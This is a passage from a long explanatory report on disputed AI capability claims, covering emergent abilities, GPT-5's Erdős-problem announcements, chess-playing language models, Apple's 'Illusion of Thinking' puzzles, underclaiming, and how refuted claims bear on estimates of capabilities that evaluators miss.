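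Surveys of many models can miss such jumps for the same reason. Berti and colleagues report a study of two sets of models from public leaderboards, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. These models differ in their training data and methods, so each may gain an ability at a different size, and the average over thousands of them will tend to rise gradually.

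### The explanation by in-context learning

According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four families of models on 22 tasks without including solved examples in the prompts. The models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one about knowledge of Hinduism and one about the grammar of invented words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities were mostly one ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the prompt, usually from a few solved examples, without further training. They also concluded that training models to follow instructions had not given them genuine reasoning.

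This explanation does not depend on the choice of metric. Under it, large models still score well when given examples, but the ability has a different name. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether larger models will bring many unforeseen skills, since one general ability is easier to monitor than the 137 separate ones on Wei's list. It changes less for safety testers, because any user can put examples in a prompt. A tester who left them out would have recorded near-chance scores for models that could do the tasks.

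The explanation also does not explain how in-context learning itself develops. One of its simplest forms is copying a pattern from earlier in the prompt, and Baherwani and colleagues saw this kind of skill appear abruptly. Berti and colleagues doubt that the 2023 conclusions apply to newer models such as DeepSeek's R1, which have had much more training in reasoning.

The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that disputes about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss what emergence is. Havlík calls an ability emergent if it arises from the cooperation of many simple parts and cannot be derived from their individual behaviour, as happens in physics and biology. An ability could meet that definition and still grow slowly, so the argument does not help to decide whether abilities appear without warning.

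### How much of the claim is left

Nobody has overturned the first part of the claim. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters could reliably add four-digit numbers and its smaller versions could not, whatever the metric. But in some cases, models described as unable to do a task did succeed at it, though very rarely, and size was partly a proxy for how much a model had learned.

The evidence against sudden appearance is strong for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers. These are cases of reinterpretation, because the scores were correct but the apparent leap came from the metric. This explanation has held up less well for multiple-choice tests. Its main support there was the rescoring of a few LaMDA tasks, and Du and colleagues have offered another plausible explanation for those results. It has failed as a general account of emergence, since later experiments found abrupt changes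 on continuous measures. But the clearest of those changes come from small models, simple tasks and single moments in training. They do not show that the abilities on the original list emerged suddenly, and nobody has retested most of those abilities in this way.

Researchers have had some success predicting the abilities of larger models from smaller ones, but it remains difficult. Berti and colleagues describe a method that trains small models directly on a task and uses the results to estimate when larger models will manage it without such training. The method worked up to a fourfold increase in scale, but no further. OpenAI reported that it had forecast some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, but acknowledged that other abilities remained unpredictable. A later study led by Schaeffer found that multiple-choice scores are hard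 to forecast because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options as well as the right one.

A jump that comes only from the metric can still matter if the metric measures what people need. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a plan with 100 necessary steps fails if any step does. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes such a plan in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. The ability will seem to appear suddenly if testers count only finished plans, but they can anticipate it by also measuring the error rate per step.

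## GPT-5 and the unsolved Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5, released two months earlier, had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were correct, but mathematicians had already published them, in some cases more than 40 years before. Like the longer dispute over emergent abilities, in which both sides accepted the scores, this one was about how to describe the results.

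Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, many about whole numbers and networks, and offered cash prizes for some. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and marks each as open or solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he had collected nearly 1,000 by August 2025.

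### Three versions of the announcement

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check whether anyone had already solved a problem. He gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of Bloom's page for Problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. According to Scientific American, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and the two searched for more.

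OpenAI staff described the results on X in mid-October. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions, in a post that 100,000 people viewed, according to Marcus's *Erdosgate*. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, called the ten problems "previously unsolved" and said they had "all been open for decades", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

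Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references he personally did not know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Sellke, Bubeck and Weil were all describing the same output. Sellke's wording was accurate and Weil's was false. Bubeck's was ambiguous, because "finding" a solution can mean working it out or looking it up.

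### What "open" meant on the list

Bloom warns on his site that the label "open" reflects only his current belief, and that there may be literature he is unaware of. Sawhney and Sellke explain in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) that in practice the label meant, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. Sawhney eventually found the solution to Problem 490 in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

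People had found old solutions before GPT-5, too. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved, in some cases only because somebody had rediscovered or verified an earlier proof. Anybody who knew the site well could have guessed that ten solutions arriving at once had come from existing literature.

### What GPT-5 had done

Sawhney and Sellke used the same kind of prompt for every open problem. They gave GPT-5 a link to the problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the site called the problem open. They did not ask for new proofs. GPT-5 located complete solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more, compared with eleven in the posts. They saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

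Some of the solutions were very hard to find. Problem 1043, from 1958, concerns the region of the plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1, for a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1. The problem is whether there is always a line onto which the region's projection has length at most 2. Pommerenke answered no in 1961, with a region whose projections are all longer than 2.386. But his answer was a brief remark between two theorems, which even the published review of his paper omitted, and most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found the remark, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them. For Problem 750, it found a paper on a slightly different question and supplied the easy step that turned the paper's result into a partial answer.

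The output was correct and useful, but it was a mistake to call the problems unsolved. This is a case of reinterpretation, and a smaller discovery made after GPT-5's release still stands. The model could search mathematics by meaning instead of by keyword, and Sawhney and Sellke were surprised by how well this worked.

Some critics then misdescribed what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney and Sellke had told GPT-5 to search the internet, and it had given them the references.

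Olson's description fits another case better. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof that the number is at least about n/2, where n is the size of the network the code is built on. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon of Princeton University had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question from scratch, it named Alon's paper.

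### The first new solutions

Bubeck and colleagues' account, published on 20 November 2025, also contained new mathematics. Sawhney and Sellke settled Problem 848 by combining an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site. In the same paper, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers judged that a language model was not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

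Early claims that AI had solved Erdős problems without human help also needed correction. In late November, Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Problem 124 alone. 科學人's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025) reports that Aristotle had proved a weaker version, and that Bloom thought the short, fairly easy solution might have been in its training data. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a solution to Problem 333, which they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. A few hours later, another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

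By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had obtained a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, from GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto used Aristotle to check it in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program can verify every step of a proof. This time nobody found an earlier solution. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the result a milestone and said the problem was solved "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt. He noted that others had proved similar results by similar methods. Later that month, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 281, which Tao considered perhaps the most unambiguous case so far, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

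Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. Even a correct Lean proof of Problem 333 would not have been a new result, because the problem had been solved 48 years earlier. GPT-5.2 Pro was also among the models credited with a batch of January solutions that included Problem 397. That problem turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*).

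Lean also doesn't guarantee that the formal statement captures the question people care about. In May 2026 a DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, all with formal proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, because some were parts or variants, and that only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved.

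Literature search still accounted for much of the progress. When another DeepMind team tested its Gemini model on 700 supposedly open conjectures, the model addressed 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five as apparently new solutions and eight as old ones found in the literature, while Quanta Magazine counts four and nine. Either way, the model produced new solutions to fewer than 1% of the conjectures.

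The prompt may also have mattered. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was. They did not report a controlled comparison, but if they are right, a tester who told the model that the problems were open would have underestimated its ability.

### From obscure problems to famous ones

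Many of the first problems solved were obscure, and Bloom describes their solutions as straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The unit distance problem, number 90 on his list, was famous, however. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number grows barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

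On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For some large sets of n points, its construction gives about n^(1+δ) pairs, with a fixed δ above zero. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin puts the gain at roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This corresponds to a δ of about 0.014. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and produced the proof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems.

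Nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened the argument. One of them, Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". His more cautious assessment of language models had appeared exactly six months earlier.

On 1 August OpenAI followed this with ten results by its then-unreleased model Astra, three of them on Erdős problems and all with Lean proofs. Bloom called them "big news". There was again a problem with existing literature, though a milder one. Scientific American reports that a key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's first announcement did not acknowledge. A co-author of the 2019 paper still called the result creative.

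Announced successes do not show how many attempts failed. To measure this, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. They gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per conjecture and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The same version of Astra solved three more in less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets.

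| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has this property, and its largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction.

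Other people's work soon reduced the number of open conjectures much further. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single OpenAI release that month, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems across mathematics. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems. The company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems the model tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, and that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days.

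One of the manuscripts proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean code, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

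By late 2026, AI could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, sometimes without human guidance, but it still failed on most of the hard open problems that researchers gave it. Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that 645 problems on Bloom's list had no full resolution on 17 October. Understanding of the results also lagged, and no mathematician yet fully understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

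### Eleven weeks

Problem 728 was solved about eleven weeks after Weil's post, so a reader who concluded in October 2025 that AI could not solve open Erdős problems would have been wrong by January 2026. The unit distance result came seven months after the post, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came thirteen months after it.

Bloom refuted only the claim that GPT-5 had solved those ten problems. His correction was little evidence that GPT-5 could not prove new results, because Sawhney and Sellke had only asked it to search the literature. Readers should have returned to roughly the opinion of GPT-5's ability that they held before the posts. A slightly lower opinion would also have been reasonable, because OpenAI's staff would probably have announced an original proof instead if they had one.

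A refuted claim about a drug usually stays refuted because the drug does not change, but Bloom's refutation applied to one model at one time, so the claim was worth checking again at the next release. Problem 848 was a reason to check even sooner, because GPT-5 itself had contributed to a new solution within five weeks of the correction.

The same reader would still have been right to distrust individual announcements. Between October and January, Barreto and Price's claim about Problem 333 failed for the same reason as Weil's, and Harmonic's claim about Problem 124 covered less than the full problem. Checking the literature and the exact statement of the problem was the right response to these claims, but neither check could show what the next model could do.

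## How the failed claims compare with each other and with discoveries that held

The table sets out the seven cases. The row on prompts covers several claims, so it has more than one outcome.

| Claim | What failed | Who found it, and how soon | Outcome | Did later models have the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts raise GPT-4 to 100% on MIT questions (2023) | Marking, and solutions in the prompts | Three MIT students, within days | Refuted | Largely, to judge by a small test in 2026 |
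| A prompt makes GPT-4o a superhuman forecaster (2024) | Probably leaked outcomes | Halawi and FutureSearch, within days | Refuted, mainly by one rerun | Yes, on ordinary questions, by 2026 |
| Short prompts or self-review improve reasoning (2022 and 2023) | Weak baselines, selected wordings, answer keys | Huang and colleagues, within months; Vaugrante and colleagues, after a year or more | Mixed; step-by-step prompting held for the models of 2022 | Yes, through training |
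| Random rewards bring out hidden reasoning in Qwen (2025) | Low baseline, contamination | Other research groups, within months | Shrank, partly reinterpreted | Yes |
| text-davinci-003 matches nine-year-olds in theory of mind (2023) | The test did not isolate the ability | Ullman, within weeks | Shrank | On many tests, but researchers disagree about what these show |
| Abilities emerge suddenly in larger models (2022) | The scoring rule | Schaeffer and colleagues, the next year | Reinterpreted for arithmetic, otherwise disputed | Not applicable, since the dispute is about how abilities appear |
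| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (2025) | The description | Bloom, within days | Reinterpreted | Yes, after about eleven weeks |

How much of a claim survived depended largely on which step had failed. Grading errors and leaked answers make scores worthless, and critics refuted outright only the two claims that relied most on them. When the fault was a weak baseline, a smaller effect usually remained. When only the name or description was wrong, the results held but their interpretation changed.

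Critics who could work from published questions, answers or programs needed only days. New experiments usually took months or longer, though Ullman wrote and tested his altered stories within weeks. People outside the original team exposed the main fault every time, but some of the original papers already contained a clue. Wei and colleagues had examined smoother measures in an appendix, and Wang and colleagues had reported that Qwen gained most of its points without any rewards. All seven claims drew wide attention, which brings critics quickly. The same faults may go unnoticed for much longer in claims that few people read.

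### A language model that could play chess

On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text rather than holding a conversation. Within a day Grant Slatton, a Twitter user, reported that it played chess at a rating of around 1800. He had tried GPT-4 earlier and concluded that it could not really play.

The rating is on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

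1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%.

A tester plays against the model by giving it the moves so far in standard notation, under a header naming two strong players, and the model continues with the next move. Four days after the model's release, Carlini (2023) published a check of its play in *Playing chess with large language models*. He connected the model to the chess site Lichess, where anyone could challenge it, and released his code. He also played a few dozen games himself, in positions that had never occurred online. He saw no illegal moves among at least a few thousand.

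In a larger test for *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher had the model play 439 games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish. He put the model's rating at about 1750, though the ratings of Stockfish's weaker levels are also estimates. The first report was close, since a player rated 1800 would expect to score 57% against one rated 1750. The older text-davinci-003 made illegal moves in 72 of its 73 games.

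Acher also found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced illegal output in 70 of the 439 games, or 16%. These outputs look less damaging when sorted by type.

| What the model wrote | Games |
|---|---|
| A final result such as "1-0", or the start of one | 53 |
| A complete move that broke the rules | 6 |
| A pawn promotion without the new piece | 6 |
| The start of a comment | 5 |

"1-0" means that White won, and in all but one of these cases the model was playing Black. Acher analysed 48 of the final positions with Stockfish and found that White was clearly winning in 44, so the model was in effect resigning. The unfinished promotions probably came from his limit of five or six tokens per move. Only about 1.4% of the games ended with a complete but illegal move.

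The ability was narrower than a human player's. Carlini constructed absurd but legal sequences of moves that led to positions from real games. The model solved chess puzzles only half as well after these sequences as after the real ones. When an opponent opened with a joke king move, it replied with the same bad move. It continued games as people might, which usually means playing well.

OpenAI may have known about the ability already. Acher quotes an employee who also put the rating at around 1800. According to Willison, in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, OpenAI said that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Training on such games hardly counts as contamination, because a new game soon reaches a position not found in any recorded game.

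Most other language models were still terrible at chess a year later. Willison reports that the blogger Dynomight then got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by working extensively on the prompt. Anyone who had concluded from ordinary conversations that GPT-4o could not play had underestimated it. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an article written to correct such underestimates, itself put the rating too low, at around 1000, as its author later noted.

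Two mathematical discoveries also held, and neither check relied on a model grader. Mathematicians could read the papers that GPT-5 cited in its October 2025 literature search, and Lean verified the proof in GPT-5.2 Pro's January 2026 solution to Erdős problem 728. In chess, a program can determine whether a move is legal and who has won.

Replication was also easy, because every new game or open problem is another test. Neel Somani's solution to problem 281, later that January, was evidence that the first success with GPT-5.2 Pro was not a fluke.

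### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Claims that models cannot do something can fail as well. In June 2025 a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses to zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. They used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
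- **Checker Jumping.** Rows of n red and n blue checkers swap places by sliding or jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Several actors, each with an agent, cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is present.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

A program checked every move in the puzzle solutions. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The ordinary versions of these models did as well as the reasoning versions, or better, on small puzzles, but did worse on medium-sized ones. Both versions failed on large puzzles. On Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also reasoned less, although they had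 tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus argued that models with such failures were very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. He conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks.

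The first objections to the Apple paper came within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people can get at most five pairs across, but the Apple team had used one with six or more pairs and given the models zeros for not solving these puzzles.

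Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these puzzles. In their response, they describe the puzzles as less suitable for testing planning but don't acknowledge that they were unsolvable. They add that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which take only 11 crossings.

**Output length.** Lawsen also argued that long solutions do not fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for n disks takes roughly

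10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

tokens. That is 40,950 for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13, so a model with 64,000 tokens cannot write out the second. Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The limit does not explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list takes about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply attributed the collapse to the limit by assuming that a model must repeat the whole list after every move. He later withdrew that assumption and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit. He then suggested that models choose to stop early, citing one that had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. This may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255, and a choice to stop early does not explain an illegal move.

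Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps. Writing the program shows that a model knows or remembers the method, but not that it can apply it hundreds of times without a mistake.

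### Why a collapse can look so sudden

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning from execution. If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, the same formula behind the sudden jumps in arithmetic scores. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of finishing falls quickly even if the model is no worse at any single move.

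| Disks | Moves | Chance of finishing at 99% per move | Chance of finishing at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A steady error rate of about 1% per move could therefore cause a collapse at eight disks, but a steady rate doesn't fit all the Apple results. The eight-disk failures suggest an average of one mistake every 40 moves. At that rate, a model would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. Larger puzzles evidently made each move less reliable, or changed how the model approached the task.

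To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and had them keep a running total. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to carry out even four steps in one go. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. Ordinary models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, but recent reasoning models did not.

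The researchers conclude that failures in long tasks should not count as an inability to reason. That depends partly on how reasoning is defined, since many people consider accurately carrying out a known procedure to be part of it. The results are stronger evidence against a fixed barrier, because the number of steps rose so much from one model to the next.

### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, which is good evidence that the length of the answer was not the main problem. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse, often moving the disks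 back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini did far better than the models Apple tested. It easily solved puzzles with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and even one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this simple pattern for 197 crossings without separating any actor from their agent. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

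*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* supports Apple's result on Tower of Hanoi but contradicts the view that Apple's result on River Crossing applies to reasoning models generally. Using a different model was useful because Apple's conclusion covered all such models.

By April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) had tested six models, including newer ones, on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable on River Crossing at every level. At the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse. No model solved the hardest water-jug puzzles, which involve measuring an exact amount with two jugs.

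Sharp drops were still common. Utsho and colleagues take them as a sign of pattern matching because they assume real reasoning would get worse gradually. But the formula they use, pᵗ, predicts a sharp drop for any solver that occasionally makes a mistake, including a person who understands the puzzle perfectly.

Other researchers have changed the set-up to prevent mistakes from accumulating. One method in *LEAD* (2026) gives the model only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a system of language models called MAKER on Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A system can make no more than about one mistake in 1.5 million moves if it is to have an even chance of completing them all. The paper reports that MAKER completed them without an error. This shows what surrounding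 software can add, but not that one model could do the same in a single answer, which was what Apple had tested.

*The Illusion of Thinking* still shows that the reasoning models of mid-2025 could not reliably write out long solutions without tools, even when they had the algorithm. Less of its River Crossing result holds up, and the collapse as a whole can be reinterpreted as a failure of execution. Its suggestion of a fundamental barrier has held up least well. Within seven months of Apple's paper, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved Erdős problem 728, although finding a proof is a different task from carrying out a long list of moves.

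### Underclaiming

Bowman (2021) described this kind of error four years earlier in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He used "underclaiming" for statements that make current AI systems look much less capable than they are. He thought researchers were overreacting to years of hype, and that a negative claim could seem modest and so escape the scrutiny a positive one would get.

In one of Bowman's examples, researchers in 2017 added misleading sentences to the texts in a reading test. The best system in their study scored 39 on one version of the altered test, compared with 81 on the original. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that same version, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems. Bowman also examined ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google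 model from 2018. A reader of such papers would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

The way questions are selected can also make a model fail a test. Some test sets contain only questions that a particular model got wrong, so that model scores zero however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. People disagree about the right answer to some questions, so a tester could even assemble a set on which a careful person scores zero. Ullman's altered stories have a milder version of this problem, because he did not report how many alterations he had tried.

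Most of the faults that produce a false discovery can therefore produce a false denial:

| Fault | In a claimed discovery | In a claimed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to MIT questions | A program failed models on unsolvable puzzles |
| Comparison | The untrained Qwen model's score was too low | Authors treated an old model's failures as current |
| Selection | Researchers emphasised the best of eleven phrases | Testers kept only the questions a model got wrong |
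| Name | Success on short stories became "theory of mind" | Slips in a long list of moves became a limit on "reasoning" |

Leakage rarely leads testers to deny an ability wrongly, since seeing the answer rarely makes a model fail. Denials have their own weakness, because the tester may not have given the model enough room to answer or the right prompt.

Bowman asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He does not propose the same rule for successes, because developers try to keep a model's successes in the next version and remove its failures. This helps explain why later models had the ability in so many of the seven cases. It also means a correct report of a failure goes out of date faster than a correct report of a success.

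### What separated the claims that held

Among the discoveries that held, the chess and problem 728 results could not have been copied, because a chess game soon leaves the known positions and problem 728 had no published solution. For GPT-5's literature search, finding the published answer was the task. Step-by-step prompting, which held for the models of its day, was tested on public benchmarks, but the sentence it added to the prompt did not reveal any answers. By contrast, the MIT prompts, the forecasting test and MATH-500 all let the model reach an answer without doing the intended work.

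The effects in the discoveries that held were also large compared with a sensible baseline. One OpenAI model broke the rules in nearly every game of chess, while another completed most games and played at a rating of about 1750. No plausible change in scoring would remove that difference, but a gain of one or two points from an emotional appeal can disappear with a different set of questions.

Some claims were also easier to test because of their wording. Another tester can measure whether a model "plays chess at around 1800", and the result does not depend on whether the model understands chess. The terms "theory of mind", "superhuman" and "reasoning" left room for dispute even when both sides accepted the scores.

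Some claims failed even though the answers could be marked exactly. A program checked every move in the Apple puzzles, and the forecasting bot's questions had definite outcomes. Openness mostly led to earlier verdicts and did not distinguish the failed claims from those that held. Carlini published his code and his claim held, while the program the MIT team published helped the students refute the team's claim.

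This section compares seven failed or disputed claims, about four discoveries that held, and one claimed limit. These are well-known cases that were chosen after their outcomes were clear, and the features above were identified afterwards. A better test would take a random sample of announcements, record these features before anyone had checked the claims, and then see which claims held. With so few cases, choosing two or three different ones could have changed the list of features.

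## How far failed claims should discount the record of hidden capabilities

The argument against trusting a test that detects no hidden ability begins with past examples of abilities that testers overlooked. Each refuted claim leaves fewer of these examples. Whether that weakens the argument depends on what the examples are meant to prove.

Step-by-step prompting in 2022 is a sound case of testers having missed an ability. One such case is enough to prove that this can happen, no matter how many other prompts turn out to be useless.

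Failed claims do, however, affect estimates of how often testers miss abilities. A regulator deciding how far to trust a test that found no hidden abilities needs to know whether testers overlook one ability in three or one in three hundred.

### Counting the misses

In an invented example, testers declare 40 abilities absent from various models, and researchers later report finding 10 of them. Critics refute four of those 10 reports. It later turns out that the researchers had rechecked only 20 of the 40 abilities.

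| What goes into the count | Overlooked | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported finds | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Finds that survived criticism | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Surviving finds among re-examined abilities | 6 | 20 | 30% |

The four refutations lower the rate by 10 points, but dividing by only the number of abilities that someone looked for again raises it above its original value. Nobody could have found the other 20 without looking again, so they shouldn't count as successes for the original testers.

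The 30% is also uncertain, because with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. It may be too high, since researchers tend to re-examine abilities they already suspect. If testers had missed only 10% of the other 20, the two extra misses would make the overall rate 8 in 40, or 20%. On the other hand, the re-examination may have missed some abilities, and refuting a report does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

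If one of the four refuted claims had merely shrunk, seven finds would remain, and the 15% would be 17.5%.

Nobody has figures like these for real models. Two batches of retests come closest. Vaugrante and colleagues could replicate only one of five prompting effects, and that one only partly. Chandak and colleagues found seriously underreported baselines in most of the seven reinforcement-learning papers they checked. Both teams measured how often announced gains fail, which helps to correct the 10 in the example but not the 40 or the 20. They also chose claims that had already attracted attention.

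### Claims that spread and abilities that nobody reports

Suppose 100 researchers test a model for an ability it does not have, and faulty tests lead five of them to conclude that it does. Those five publish their discovery. Most of the other 95 don't think their results are worth publishing, so readers see five apparently independent reports of the ability and few if any that contradict them.

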